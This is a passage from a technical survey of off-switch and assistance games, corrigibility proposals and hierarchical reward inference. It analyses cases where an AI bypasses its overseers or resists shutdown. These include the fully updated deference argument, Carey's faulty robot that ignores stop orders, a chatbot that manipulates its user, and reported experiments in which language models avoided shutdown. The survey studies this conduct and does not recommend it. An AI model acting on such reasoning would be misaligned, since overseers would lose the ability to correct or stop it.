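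| Earlier principals | $q$ and $\Delta$ with $\alpha = 1$ | $q$ and $\Delta$ with $\alpha = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 and 0.11 | 0.167 and 0.67 |
| 22 | 0.022 and 0 | 0.093 and 0.33 |
| 50 | 0.010 and −0.05 | 0.045 and 0.11 |
| 110 | 0.005 and −0.08 | 0.022 and 0 |

The concentration parameter $\alpha$ sets how many earlier principals must agree before the assistant stops giving new ones the chance to object. A principal who values the action at −5 would stop it nine times out of ten if asked. With $\alpha = 1$, the assistant would ask this principal if they were 20th in line, but would not ask the same person if they were 30th.

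The principal's reliability matters as much as $\alpha$. Deference lasts for $247\alpha$ earlier principals if the error rate is 1%, but for only $9.5\alpha$ if it is 20%. If the principal never errs, $\Delta$ is always positive because $q$ never reaches zero.

Adding a prior on $\alpha$ helps only a little. Suppose the designer gives $\alpha = 1$ and $\alpha = 5$ equal probability. Unanimous principals are evidence that people vary little, so after 25 of them $\alpha = 1$ is 26 times as likely as $\alpha = 5$. The assistant stops deferring at that point, only three principals later than the 22 it would have needed if the designer had been sure of $\alpha = 1$. Yet if 5% of a population valued the action at −5, 22 principals would still be unanimous about a third of the time.

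With a finite mixture, the result depends on whether any type has no members yet. If every type already has members and they all value the action at +1, the probability of a value of −5 is zero, so the assistant never asks a principal who might err.

A Gaussian process can preserve deference for longer. In the earlier example of users who share a mean function, the eleventh user's reward had a mean of 0.96 and a variance of 0.23 when most of the variance was shared across users, which gives $\Delta = 0.004$ with a rational human. When most of the variance was specific to individual users, the mean was 0.69 and the variance 0.86, which gives $\Delta = 0.12$.

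Data from more users can't reduce the variance below the part that comes from differences between individuals. Under Agrawal and colleagues' threshold, the assistant would keep deferring to a noisily rational principal, however many users came before, if $\beta$ were above 10 in the first version or above 2.5 in the second. Under the Dirichlet process, by contrast, the probability of a new type keeps shrinking, so any fixed error rate above zero eventually ends deference.

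### Private information on both sides

So far the human has known everything relevant about the action. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side knows something that the other doesn't. In one example, an assistant has obtained code to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are:

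| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user learns nothing about the code from its proposal. The user then does best to allow the code to run on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, the average rises to 7/4, the highest possible. Both are therefore better off on average when the assistant sometimes bypasses the user, even though the user is perfectly rational, shares its interests, and would have wanted to stop legacy code on version 2.0.

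Garber and colleagues proved that if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, the assistant can always defer without loss. If the assistant knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can reduce deference. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always defers when the user sees only the first digit of the version number. When the user sees the whole number, the assistant's best policy is to run one kind of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3.

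Letting the assistant send messages does not reliably make it defer more. If it can pass on everything it knows, it can always defer. But if its vocabulary is limited, adding a single message can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. These examples were constructed to show that such reversals are possible, and they don't establish how common they are.

The human's private information can also be the preference itself. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an AI system chooses whether to proceed or ask, and a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it, but there is no uncertainty about preferences. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds that uncertainty to the same interface. For example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf, and its sensors show that the shelf is about to give way. The operator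 can't see this, and the robot doesn't know how much the operator would mind an accident.

For one type of operator, the grab is worth −840 on a broken shelf and +430 on a sound one. For the other type, it is never harmful. Asking costs 100. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is broken, an operator of the first type will stop the grab. The robot should then ask whenever the probability $b$ of that type satisfies

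$$840\,b > 100,$$

which means $b$ above about 0.12. How often shelves are broken doesn't affect the threshold, because the robot already knows that this one is.

A hierarchical prior would supply $b$. Suppose again that the prior is a Dirichlet process with $\alpha = 1$, and that a fresh draw is equally likely to be either type. After four earlier operators who didn't mind accidents, $b$ is 0.10, so the robot goes ahead without asking, although it knows that the shelf will collapse.

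Even a robot with $b = 0.5$ may not ask. If the operator sees the question as routine and thinks that 30% of shelves are broken, the grab looks worth $0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49$, so the operator would approve it. The robot therefore gains nothing by asking, and the load falls. Tong proposes designing the interface so that a question is credible evidence of danger, for example by making questions rare.

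Assistants that would each consult a human if alone can bypass that human when there are several of them. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents that each control an advertising campaign under the same manager. Each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1, and $\beta = 1$. Since 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.5, each would wait for the manager's decision if the other agent were off. But running both campaigns splits the budget. If one agent launches and the other waits, the manager may run only the first campaign, which the waiting agent expects to do badly. If neither agent randomizes, the only stable outcome is that both launch without asking. If the campaigns' values simply added up, each agent would still have an incentive to wait.

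### Learning from choices before asking

In the original game, the robot's belief is given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) instead has the robot form its belief from data. The human first sends a message made up of choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The robot starts with a Gaussian process prior over the human's utility and updates it on these choices. It then decides whether to serve a new recipe, keep the old one, or ask.

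Let the robot's belief about the difference in value between the new recipe and the old one have mean $m$ and variance $v$. If the human compares them with a normal error of variance $\sigma^2$ on each, as in the probit model, their result simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{v}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{s}\right) - |m|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{v + 2\sigma^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 0$, this is the formula for a rational human. Take $m = 1$ and a human who recognizes an improvement of 1 correctly 80% of the time. If $v = 1$, $\Delta$ is −0.05 and the robot should act, whereas with a rational human $\Delta$ would be 0.083. If $v = 4$, $\Delta$ is 0.29 and the robot should ask.

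The kernel's length scale affects $v$. Before any choices, with a prior variance of 1 and recipes one unit apart, $v$ is 0.79 if the length scale is 1 but only 0.01 if it is 10. If the human is rational, $\Delta$ is 0.35 in the first case and 0.04 in the second, so a robot with the longer length scale has little incentive to ask.

A robot that keeps only its best estimate of the utility has $v = 0$, so it never gains by asking a fallible human. Benavoli and colleagues checked this with 1,000 simulated people, who each made 30 noisy choices. The robot with a single estimate never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, with little difference between using the Laplace approximation and sampling from the exact skewed posterior. The simulated people's utilities also came from Gaussian processes, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't test the prior against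 real tastes. The paper leaves open whether designers could use knowledge of human utilities to build priors that favour deference, especially when the stakes are high.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that people forced to choose between options they can't compare look irrational to a robot with an ordinary choice model, because it treats their reversals as error. In the formula above, a larger $\sigma$ lowers $\Delta$, so the robot becomes less likely to defer to people who were only asked questions they couldn't answer. Here too, the remedy is to let them abstain.

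The same paper proposes a different basis for obeying a shutdown instruction. The robot would rank obeying it above every other goal, so that no amount of success at a task could outweigh it. Obedience would not depend on $\Delta$ or on how many earlier principals had agreed. But the ranking covers only instructions that the human gives. Whether the robot asks before it books a hotel or changes a recipe would still depend on its uncertainty about what the person wants.

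## How deference is lost through learning or a wrong prior

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's reply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this possibility into an objection to the whole approach, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Another objection is that a robot's model of human preferences may contain a mistake that no instruction can correct.

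### Learning first and acting alone afterwards

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains Yudkowsky's argument with an AI system that assigns equal probability to three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The system infers that blue paperclips were wrong, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples at 50% each.

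To put numbers on its options, let 1 be the most the system could achieve under the true theory, and suppose that red paperclips are worthless to people who want staples, and the reverse. Let $h$ be what people would achieve by themselves after switching the system off, and $c$ the loss from spending time on learning:

| What the system does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Makes only red paperclips, only staples, or half of each | 0.5 |
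| Lets people switch it off | $h$ |
| Resists, finds out which theory is true, then acts on it | $1 - c$ |

Without the last option, the system accepts shutdown whenever $h$ is above 0.5. With $n$ equally likely theories, the threshold is only $1/n$, so a very uncertain system would defer even to people who are bad at getting what they want. With the last option, if $h = 0.8$ and $c = 0.05$, the system expects 0.95 from resisting and 0.8 from shutting down, so it resists. Even before it has finished learning, the system has a reason to keep itself running if it expects to find the answer later.

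A designer probably can't preserve deference by making preferences hard to learn from observation. The system gains by deferring only if people act differently depending on which theory of their preferences is true, and in that case it can learn the theory by watching them. If people would instead act much the same under every remaining theory, and do fairly well under all of them, a more capable system could probably find something that does better under all of them.

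Some uncertainty may remain after the system has seen all the evidence it can get. It then chooses the option $x$ that maximizes

$$\bar U(x) = \sum_i P(U_i \mid \text{all evidence})\, U_i(x),$$

which is a single, fixed utility function. This is the averaging result that Ramachandran and Amir proved for reward functions. A system that is 70% sure about red paperclips and expects never to learn more has no more reason to accept shutdown than one that is certain.

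The system could treat the programmer's lunge as evidence that all its theories are wrong, but only if its prior includes another theory that explains the lunge. It would then update its belief in that theory too, and act on the result.

### Whether resisting would be a mistake

If people's true preferences are among the system's theories and its probabilities are accurate, the system resists being switched off only when people do better on average, by their own standards, if it stays on. In the example, they get 0.95 instead of 0.8. Resistance therefore harms people only if the prior leaves out their true preferences or the system's beliefs are otherwise inaccurate. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference reduces to a wrong prior plus the difficulty of keeping beliefs accurate. That difficulty may be great, since developers under competitive pressure may select systems for capability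 rather than accurate beliefs.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, made a similar point in an exchange with Yudkowsky that *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reproduces. Russell objected that the paperclip example requires a prior that gives probability zero to everything else people might want. He added that if the prior omits the true utility function but includes one that would deliver 99.9% of the value, people would probably still do much better than they would on their own. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule anyone can currently state would end up far from human values by the time more evidence was not worth collecting.

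So the two disagree mainly about how wrong the final average would be. Russell's 99.9% refers to the value people would receive, and a reward function can predict nearly all of a person's choices without delivering that much value. The earlier model that ignored violent braking would predict a passenger's choices well if few drives involved it, but a car that used the model to plan might brake violently on every trip.

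Russell also asked what is wrong with a system that only keeps observing. If observing might do harm, say by blocking a railway line, the system can't be sure that people would allow it, so it has a reason to ask permission. This holds as long as the system assigns some probability to people having a good reason to refuse. Observation and questions can also have side effects. Neth notes that an assistant's proposals might change its user's preferences, and that the assistant could have an incentive, which an off switch would not remove, to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

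Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument. Once a system has all the evidence, uncertainty no longer makes it accept correction, so designers still need a learning procedure that would find the right answer from unlimited data. Christiano regards finding such a procedure as the hard part. Many researchers became interested in systems that accept correction because they doubted that anyone could write one, and Armstrong and Mindermann's work on irrational people supports that doubt. According to Christiano, Russell thinks the problem may be hard in the limit, but cognitive science may keep pace with AI, so that designers always have a model of people good enough for current systems. Christiano finds this mostly plausible for a short transitional period, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science.

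Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agrees that a fully updated system would prevent people from shutting it down. But Shah thinks it would be fine for the system to maximize expected utility if its designers had somehow solved the problems with the prior. He describes such a system as aligned but not corrigible, meaning that it would not be willing to accept correction. However, people would need to know that the prior was right before they gave up the ability to stop the system.

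### What a hierarchical prior changes

With a single principal and no data about anyone else, a hierarchical prior is equivalent to an ordinary one, so Yudkowsky's argument applies unchanged. With other principals, the hierarchy can include a wider range of preferences and keep the system uncertain about each new person for longer, but this extra uncertainty disappears quickly once the system observes that person.

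In the earlier Gaussian process example, the eleventh user's reward had a variance of 0.23 if most variation was shared and 0.86 if most of it was individual. A single rating from that user, with noise variance 0.1, reduces these to 0.070 and 0.090. Ten ratings reduce them to 0.0096 and 0.0099, so by then the system's prior about how much people differ has little effect on the remaining variance.

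Some questions would remain uncertain however much data the system had, such as how far a person's consistent choices reflect strong preferences rather than careful choosing. The system averages over the possible answers using weights from the hyperprior, so the hyperprior helps determine the fixed utility function the system finally acts on. A designer who is unsure of the hyperprior can add another level above it, but that new top level is also fixed.

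### A sign error in the reward function

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies assistance games in which the programmers may have made a mistake. In the first game, the human's preferences depend on a parameter $\theta$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows $\theta$ and the robot doesn't. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta = 0$ and −50 if $\theta = 1$. Before the robot chooses, the human recommends an action. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth $2 + 52\theta$, and the robot doesn't know that this error is possible.

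A faulty robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and $\theta = 1$, and the human loses 50. Those cases contribute −2.5 to the expected value of the game. The other 95% are worth at most 2 each, so they contribute at most 1.9, and the human expects to lose by playing.

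Carey then let the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot had started on the risky course. A Bayesian robot treats the order as evidence about $\theta$. But the faulty robot rates continuing above stopping under both values of $\theta$, so it can only interpret the order as one of the rare human errors its choice model allows. It continues, and the expected value of the game remains negative.

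The result changes if the programmers hard-code the robot to stop on command. The human can recommend the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. A working robot follows the recommendation and delivers 1, while a faulty robot ignores it but then stops, for a value of 0. The expected value is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9.$$

This protection fails if the robot can reach its goal without passing the point where the human can stop it. A faulty robot takes that route, and the loss is again 50. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably help. If the reward is large, working robots shut down too, and the game is worth nothing. If the reward equals what the robot would have expected from continuing, its behaviour depends on small details. It goes past the switch if avoiding it is slightly inconvenient, but avoids it if, for instance, it can use the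 switch's parts for something else.

The earlier theorems on obedience assume that the robot has the correct posterior over $\theta$, and Carey identifies this assumption as the one that fails. In the off-switch game, the faulty robot gives zero probability to the action being harmful, so it has no incentive to wait. More data about $\theta$ can't help, because under the wrong formula no value of $\theta$ makes the risky action bad. An incorrect prior leads to the same result with minor changes to the game. Comparing the robot's predictions with the human's choices would not catch every such error, since a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one may predict those choices perfectly and still do the wrong thing.

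Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" unless the system is uncertain about everything that might matter. The 10% error rate is an assumption of the game, so it isn't evidence of how common such mistakes are. But people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong, which is when the theorems' assumptions are least likely to hold.

### A prior over the system's own mistakes

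A wider prior could correct this particular error. Suppose that the faulty robot gives probability $\delta$ to having a sign error, and that people order a shutdown by mistake once in 200 times. If the robot considers only the shutdown order, it continues when

$$0.005\,[56(1-\delta) + 2\delta] > 0.995 \times 50\,\delta.$$

The left side is the expected gain from continuing when the order was a mistake, and the right side is the expected loss from continuing when it was correct. The robot therefore obeys if $\delta$ is above about 0.0056, or 1 in 180. A robot that knew the true error rate of 10% would stop.

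A robot with a hierarchical prior could learn $\delta$ from other robots. If the hyperprior on the error rate is uniform and all $M$ earlier robots had the correct sign, $\delta$ is $1/(M+2)$. After 177 such robots, $\delta$ falls below the threshold, and from then on a faulty robot ignores the order. The assistant that stopped asking its users after enough of them had agreed lost its deference in the same way.

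This repair also covers only the kinds of error the designer anticipated. If the mistake is in the hyperprior or in the code that calculates $\delta$, no higher level can correct it.

### Conditions for human control

*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that deference based on uncertainty weakens if the system is overconfident or the human is irrational. Other proposals are meant to make a system accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty about preferences.

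Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, defined three conditions that together guarantee that a system is not harmful on average:

- obedience: the system shuts down whenever a person asks it to;
- vigilance: the person asks whenever, given what they know, continuing would be worse than shutting down;
- caution: shutting the system down never leaves the person worse off, on average, than a neutral level of zero.

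This result follows because a vigilant person asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and an obedient system complies. The person therefore does at least as well as if the system had always shut down, and the caution condition ensures that the value of that outcome is at least zero. Caution is needed because a system could otherwise make itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to stop it.

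A system can also shut down at the right times without being obedient. Carey and Everitt give the example of a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user said. This benefits the user given their current values, but the same chatbot would do harm if the user came to care only about being obeyed. Carey and Everitt proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that always shuts down when it should must also obey a vigilant person. One assumption is that the system remains uncertain about the person's values. A fully updated system no longer meets this assumption, so the proof does not apply to it.

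Carey and Everitt also proposed an algorithm that pursues its task subject to all three conditions. They acknowledge a drawback, which is that vigilance and caution are defined by the person's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could simply build a system to maximize it. In practice, designers would need approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan in front of the user, or penalties for actions that are hard to reverse.

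### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a system five separate objectives, in descending order of weight: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The deference objective pays +1 for waiting for approval and −1 for acting without it. With weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$ and task rewards between $-B$ and $B$, a system that acts without waiting loses $2\alpha_1$ and can gain at most $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$ from the objectives that could favour acting. If the weights satisfy

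$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5,$$

the system always waits, however certain it is and however many earlier users agreed.

Without the bound $B$, a large enough task reward could outweigh deference. Benavoli and colleagues need no such bound because they give shutdown instructions absolute priority.

Nayebi proves that if a system has to learn its objectives, the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the learning errors. This bound helps with small errors but not with one like Carey's. Reversing the sign of the deference objective changes the total by up to $2\alpha_1$, which is enough to push the bound above 1, where it guarantees nothing. Nayebi also proves that a fully corrigible system can still do harm, so a good outcome depends on a vigilant human. A system that waits for approval of everything also needs someone to give that approval. For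 tasks with many steps, the theorem on net benefit requires the expected task value in every safe situation to be at least the maximum value of a single step, a condition that almost no real task would meet.

### Making a system neutral about when it stops

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, suggests training systems to have preferences only between courses of action with the same number of steps before shutdown. The system has no preference between courses of different lengths and chooses between them at random. No improvement to the longer course makes the system choose it reliably.

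Ordinary indifference is more fragile than the incomplete preferences of Thornley's systems. If a system is exactly indifferent between shutting down early and running longer, a slight improvement to the longer option makes it prefer to stay on. People have incomplete preferences too. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

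Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such a system maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for different lengths of time. It behaves as though nothing it did could affect when it shuts down, so it has no reason to give anything up to run longer. This holds even if its only preference is for more paperclips, so its designers don't need to get its preferences right, and nothing it learns about its user will lead it to resist shutdown.

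*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train such systems. The system gets less reward for repeatedly choosing courses of action of the same length and can't remember which lengths it chose before, so its best strategy is to choose the length at random. The method worked well on simple reinforcement learning agents. But it doesn't make a system ask its user whether to book a hotel, because both answers might lead to courses of the same length.

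### How hard the shutdown problem is

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown depends on assumptions that its proponents have not defended. A theorem by Thornley gives conditions under which an agent that expects to do better by staying on will prevent people from pressing its off switch. Thorstad replies that a request can change what an agent prefers. For example, a dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but drops it when told to. An urgent request to stop is also evidence that continuing is dangerous, and Thorstad cites assistance games as a standard solution based on this point.

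Carey's faulty robot is a counterexample to the claim that a request always works as evidence. Thorstad argues that someone must show that real systems would be as confused about human wishes as Carey's robot, or care as little about them. Thorstad's paper reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 language models worked on mathematics problems and learned partway through that continuing would trigger their shutdown. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An explicit instruction to allow it cut the rate to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. In follow-up work at Google DeepMind, three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the researchers explained how to carry out the shutdown. This suggests that ambiguous instructions caused much of the resistance, although none of these tests involved a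 task where continuing would do serious harm.

Thorstad also objects that neutrality about length makes systems less useful. Suppose a system can choose between a short run, in which it can collect 1 coin, and a long run, in which it can collect 100. An ordinary agent takes the long run, while a neutral one picks at random and averages about 50 coins. The gap grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable. Whether training for neutrality is worth this loss depends on how likely the system is to resist shutdown without it, which Thorstad considers unsettled.

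## Simulations that recover known reward functions

Whether a system should ask its user or act alone depends on how well it can infer what the user wants. Many researchers test that inference by choosing one or more reward functions, simulating agents that follow them, and checking whether a method can recover the reward functions from the agents' behaviour.

Two common scores are value loss and the adjusted Rand index. Value loss is the true reward lost by following the best plan for the inferred reward function instead of the best plan for the true one. It ignores differences between reward functions that don't change the best plan in the test environment. The adjusted Rand index is used for methods that sort recordings of behaviour into types. It is 1 if the inferred groups match the true ones exactly, and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

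### Learning a population from several tasks

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested a full hierarchical prior in 2011. In their first model, the hyperprior covers both how rewards vary between tasks and how reliably the demonstrators choose. Their simplest algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw a population distribution from the hyperprior.
2. Use it to draw a reward function and a level of reliability for each task.
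3. Calculate how probable each task's demonstration is under that task's draw, and multiply these probabilities together.
4. Repeat many times, then average the reward functions, weighting each round by its product from step 3.

A round gets much weight only if its draws suit every task. If one draw in 100 suits each task, only about one round in $10^{20}$ suits all ten tasks. Longer demonstrations make such rounds even rarer, because fewer reward functions fit them. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also tried a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which moves step by step from one candidate to another and accepts a move more readily if the new candidate fits better. This sampler did slightly better on a small task with five states.

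Their second model avoids the softmax formula. The system first infers the demonstrator's policy, which is the rule by which the demonstrator picks actions. It then considers how far that policy might fall short of the best one. For a shortfall of at most $\varepsilon$, it keeps every reward function under which the policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, and a prior on $\varepsilon$ makes small shortfalls more probable than large ones. If there are finitely many candidate reward functions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and the system samples $K$ policies, the expected error in its estimate of a plan's value is at most

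$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}}\left(2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\ln K}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 10,000 samples the bound is 0.70, on a scale where total reward can reach 20. In the five-state task, this model did consistently better than simply imitating the demonstrator, while the first model converged slowly.

The main comparison used randomly generated decision problems. Each task had its own reward function and one 50-step demonstration. With 20 tasks, a flat model found plans that beat the demonstrator's behaviour, and the hierarchical model found even better ones. The hierarchical model's advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the flat model slowly got worse.

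The flat model got worse because it assumed that all the demonstrations came from one reward function. The experiment therefore shows that allowing for differences between tasks improves performance. It provides less evidence about the value of learning a hyperprior, since testing that would require a comparison with a fixed prior applied separately to each task. The planted rewards also came from a Dirichlet distribution with randomly drawn parameters, the same kind of hierarchy that the method assumes.

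### Sorting recordings into types

In those tests, each demonstration was labeled with its task. Choi and Kim removed the labels, so their system had to infer both which demonstrations shared a reward function and what the reward functions were. Their sampler alternates between two steps, and one pass through both is called a sweep.

In the first step, the sampler takes each recording in turn and proposes a type for it by the Chinese restaurant rule, given the types of all the other recordings. If it proposes a new type, it draws a reward function for that type from the base distribution. It then moves recording $X$ from its old reward function $r$ to the proposed one, $r^*$, with probability

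$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(X \mid r^*)}{P(X \mid r)}\right\}.$$

The sizes of the types don't appear in this ratio because the proposal has already taken them into account.

In the second step, the sampler adjusts each type's reward function. It proposes

$$r^* = r + \frac{\tau^2}{2}\nabla \log f(r) + \tau\epsilon,$$

where $f$ is the posterior for all the recordings in that type, up to a constant, $\tau$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is random normal noise. The gradient $\nabla \log f$ points towards more probable reward functions, so the sampler wastes fewer proposals than it would by moving in random directions. A Metropolis–Hastings test then accepts or rejects the proposal.

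Adding new types is the slow part of sampling because each one starts with a random reward function, which usually fits badly even when the recording needs its own type. If the sampler proposes a new type for a recording in 5% of sweeps, and one random reward function in 50 fits well enough to be kept, it would take 1,000 sweeps on average for the recording to get its own type.

The motorway test used the six features described earlier and three simulated drivers. One liked to drive fast in the left lane and avoid collisions, and another liked to do the same in the right lane. The third drove slowly and preferred to hit other cars. The system saw three recordings of each driver, with 40 steps per recording. Choi and Kim averaged the results over ten such sets of data:

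| Method | Value loss | Types found | Value loss for a new driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate inference for each recording | 0.52 | – | 0.41 |
| Mixture with at most three types | 4.53 | 2.2 | 4.14 |
| Mixture with at most six types | 0.89 | 3.1 | 0.82 |
| Dirichlet process | 0.36 | 3.1 | 0.30 |

The mixture with three types did worst, even though three was the correct number. It used a method by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues that alternates between assigning recordings to types and refitting each type's reward function. This method can get stuck on a grouping that no small change improves, and here it often merged two drivers. When the mixture was allowed six types, its loss fell by four fifths, so most of the gap between 4.53 and 0.36 probably comes from the search method rather than the prior. A fairer test of the two priors would run the same sampler on both.

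The comparison with separate inference is cleaner because both methods use the same choice model and a fixed prior over feature weights. Grouping the recordings cut the value loss by about 30%. But in a smaller test on an 8-by-8 grid, grouping gave almost no benefit when there were only a few recordings per agent, because the system couldn't yet tell the agents apart. A Dirichlet process can pool data from similar people only once there is enough data on each person to detect the similarity.

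### Applying the result to somebody new

An assistant with many past users would benefit from reusing what it has learned instead of rerunning the whole sampler for each new user. Choi and Kim's method weights each type from the finished run by its size and how well it explains the new user's recording, then averages the types' reward functions. The prior also allows for a new type. To save computation, the method represents all possible new types by a single reward function, the one that best explains the new user's recording under the base distribution.

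This shortcut can greatly overstate the chance that somebody belongs to a new type. The earlier newcomer answered ten questions and fitted none of the three existing types. A reward function drawn at random gives those answers a probability of 1 in 1,024. The best-fitting reward function agrees with all ten answers and gives them a probability of $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, 110 times as high. With 1,000 earlier principals, the exact calculation gave a new type a probability of 19%, while the shortcut gives it 96%. An assistant that used the shortcut would rely much more on the newcomer's own choices and much less on other people's.

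The motorway test couldn't reveal this problem, because Choi and Kim picked the "new" driver at random from the same three. The low loss of 0.30 shows that the system can recognize a familiar type, which is easier than noticing an unfamiliar one.

They also applied the method to recordings from four players of a Mario game, with three recordings per player. They knew the players' styles but had not specified their reward functions in advance. The Dirichlet process found five groups. It placed one recording of a player who collected coins in the expert's group, and one recording of a player who hunted enemies in a group by itself. For the other coin-collecting recordings, the method inferred a reward of 1.00 for coins and −0.81 for killing enemies, which matches the player's style.

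### Learning which features matter

Every planted reward on the motorway was a weighted sum of features. Levine and colleagues planted rewards that no weighted sum of their features could express, and used a Gaussian process to recover them. They studied one demonstrator at a time, so their method tests a flexible prior rather than a hierarchy across people. Its kernel has a separate weight for each feature:

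$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j (x_j - x'_j)^2\right).$$

The weight $w_j$ equals $1/\ell_j^2$, where $\ell_j$ is the length scale for feature $j$, so a feature with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the inferred reward. The method chooses the rewards and weights together to make the demonstrations as probable as possible while keeping the reward function simple. It also penalizes each weight by $\log(1 + w_j)$, which pushes the weights of irrelevant features towards zero.

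The calculation involves inverting a matrix with one row for each situation, and the work grows with the cube of the number of rows. Levine and colleagues therefore learned rewards directly at only a few "inducing points" and used the Gaussian process mean to fill in the rest. With an eighth as many points, the inversion takes about 1/512 of the work. They used all the situations in the demonstrations as inducing points, plus some random ones.

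The first test was a 32-by-32 grid scattered with coloured objects. A cell was good if it lay within three steps of one colour and within two steps of another, bad if it was near only the first colour, and worth nothing otherwise, so the effect of the first colour depended on the second. With 16 or more eight-step recordings, the Gaussian process led to plans as good as those based on the true reward. This held as the number of colours rose from two to twelve, although only two affected the reward. Linear methods did consistently worse.

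The second test was a motorway with police cars. The simulated driver went as fast as possible, except that within two car-lengths of the police it never exceeded double the speed of traffic. With simple yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than earlier methods on the roads where it had learned, but much better on new roads. The earlier methods had found reward functions that explained the observed driving using the wrong features. A researcher who tested them only on the original roads would have missed most of the error, just as an observer who never saw the roadworks couldn't tell the two commuting rewards apart.

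Levine and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were hard for linear methods. They expected a linear method to do about as well as theirs if the designer already had features whose weighted sum gave the true reward. The results therefore don't show how often real preferences need a more flexible prior.

The method also treats the filled-in rewards as certain. It plans with their mean alone and discards the variance, which an assistant would need to decide when to ask. Levine and colleagues suggested that a system could use the variance to avoid situations with uncertain rewards, or to request more demonstrations there, but they left this for future work.

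### Simple goals for parts of a task

*Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) explains complicated behaviour with several simple reward functions rather than one complicated one. It divides the behaviour into pieces and gives each piece its own reward function, which it interprets as a subgoal. As *Hierarchical Task Decomposition for Execution Monitoring and Error Recovery* (2025) explains, Michini and How's prior is a Dirichlet process mixture over segments of a demonstration. The "types" are stages of one task, and the system learns how many there are.

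Inferring subgoals worked about as well as other methods on simple examples, and it also handled tasks that end where they began, on which existing algorithms failed. Someone who walks to a shop and back finishes at home, so a single reward for reaching a place can't easily explain the trip, but two subgoals, the shop and then home, can.

For an assistant, what counts as a type depends on the model. Choi and Kim's model assumes that each recording has one fixed reward function, so a user who wants short answers in the morning and long ones in the evening could look like two people. Under Michini and How's model, the same user could be one person with two subgoals.

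### Sharing an average instead of a type

Types are useful if people fall into distinct groups. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that people's reward functions lie close to a common average. If $\theta_i$ stands for the reward weights of agent $i$ and $D_i$ for its behaviour, their method maximizes

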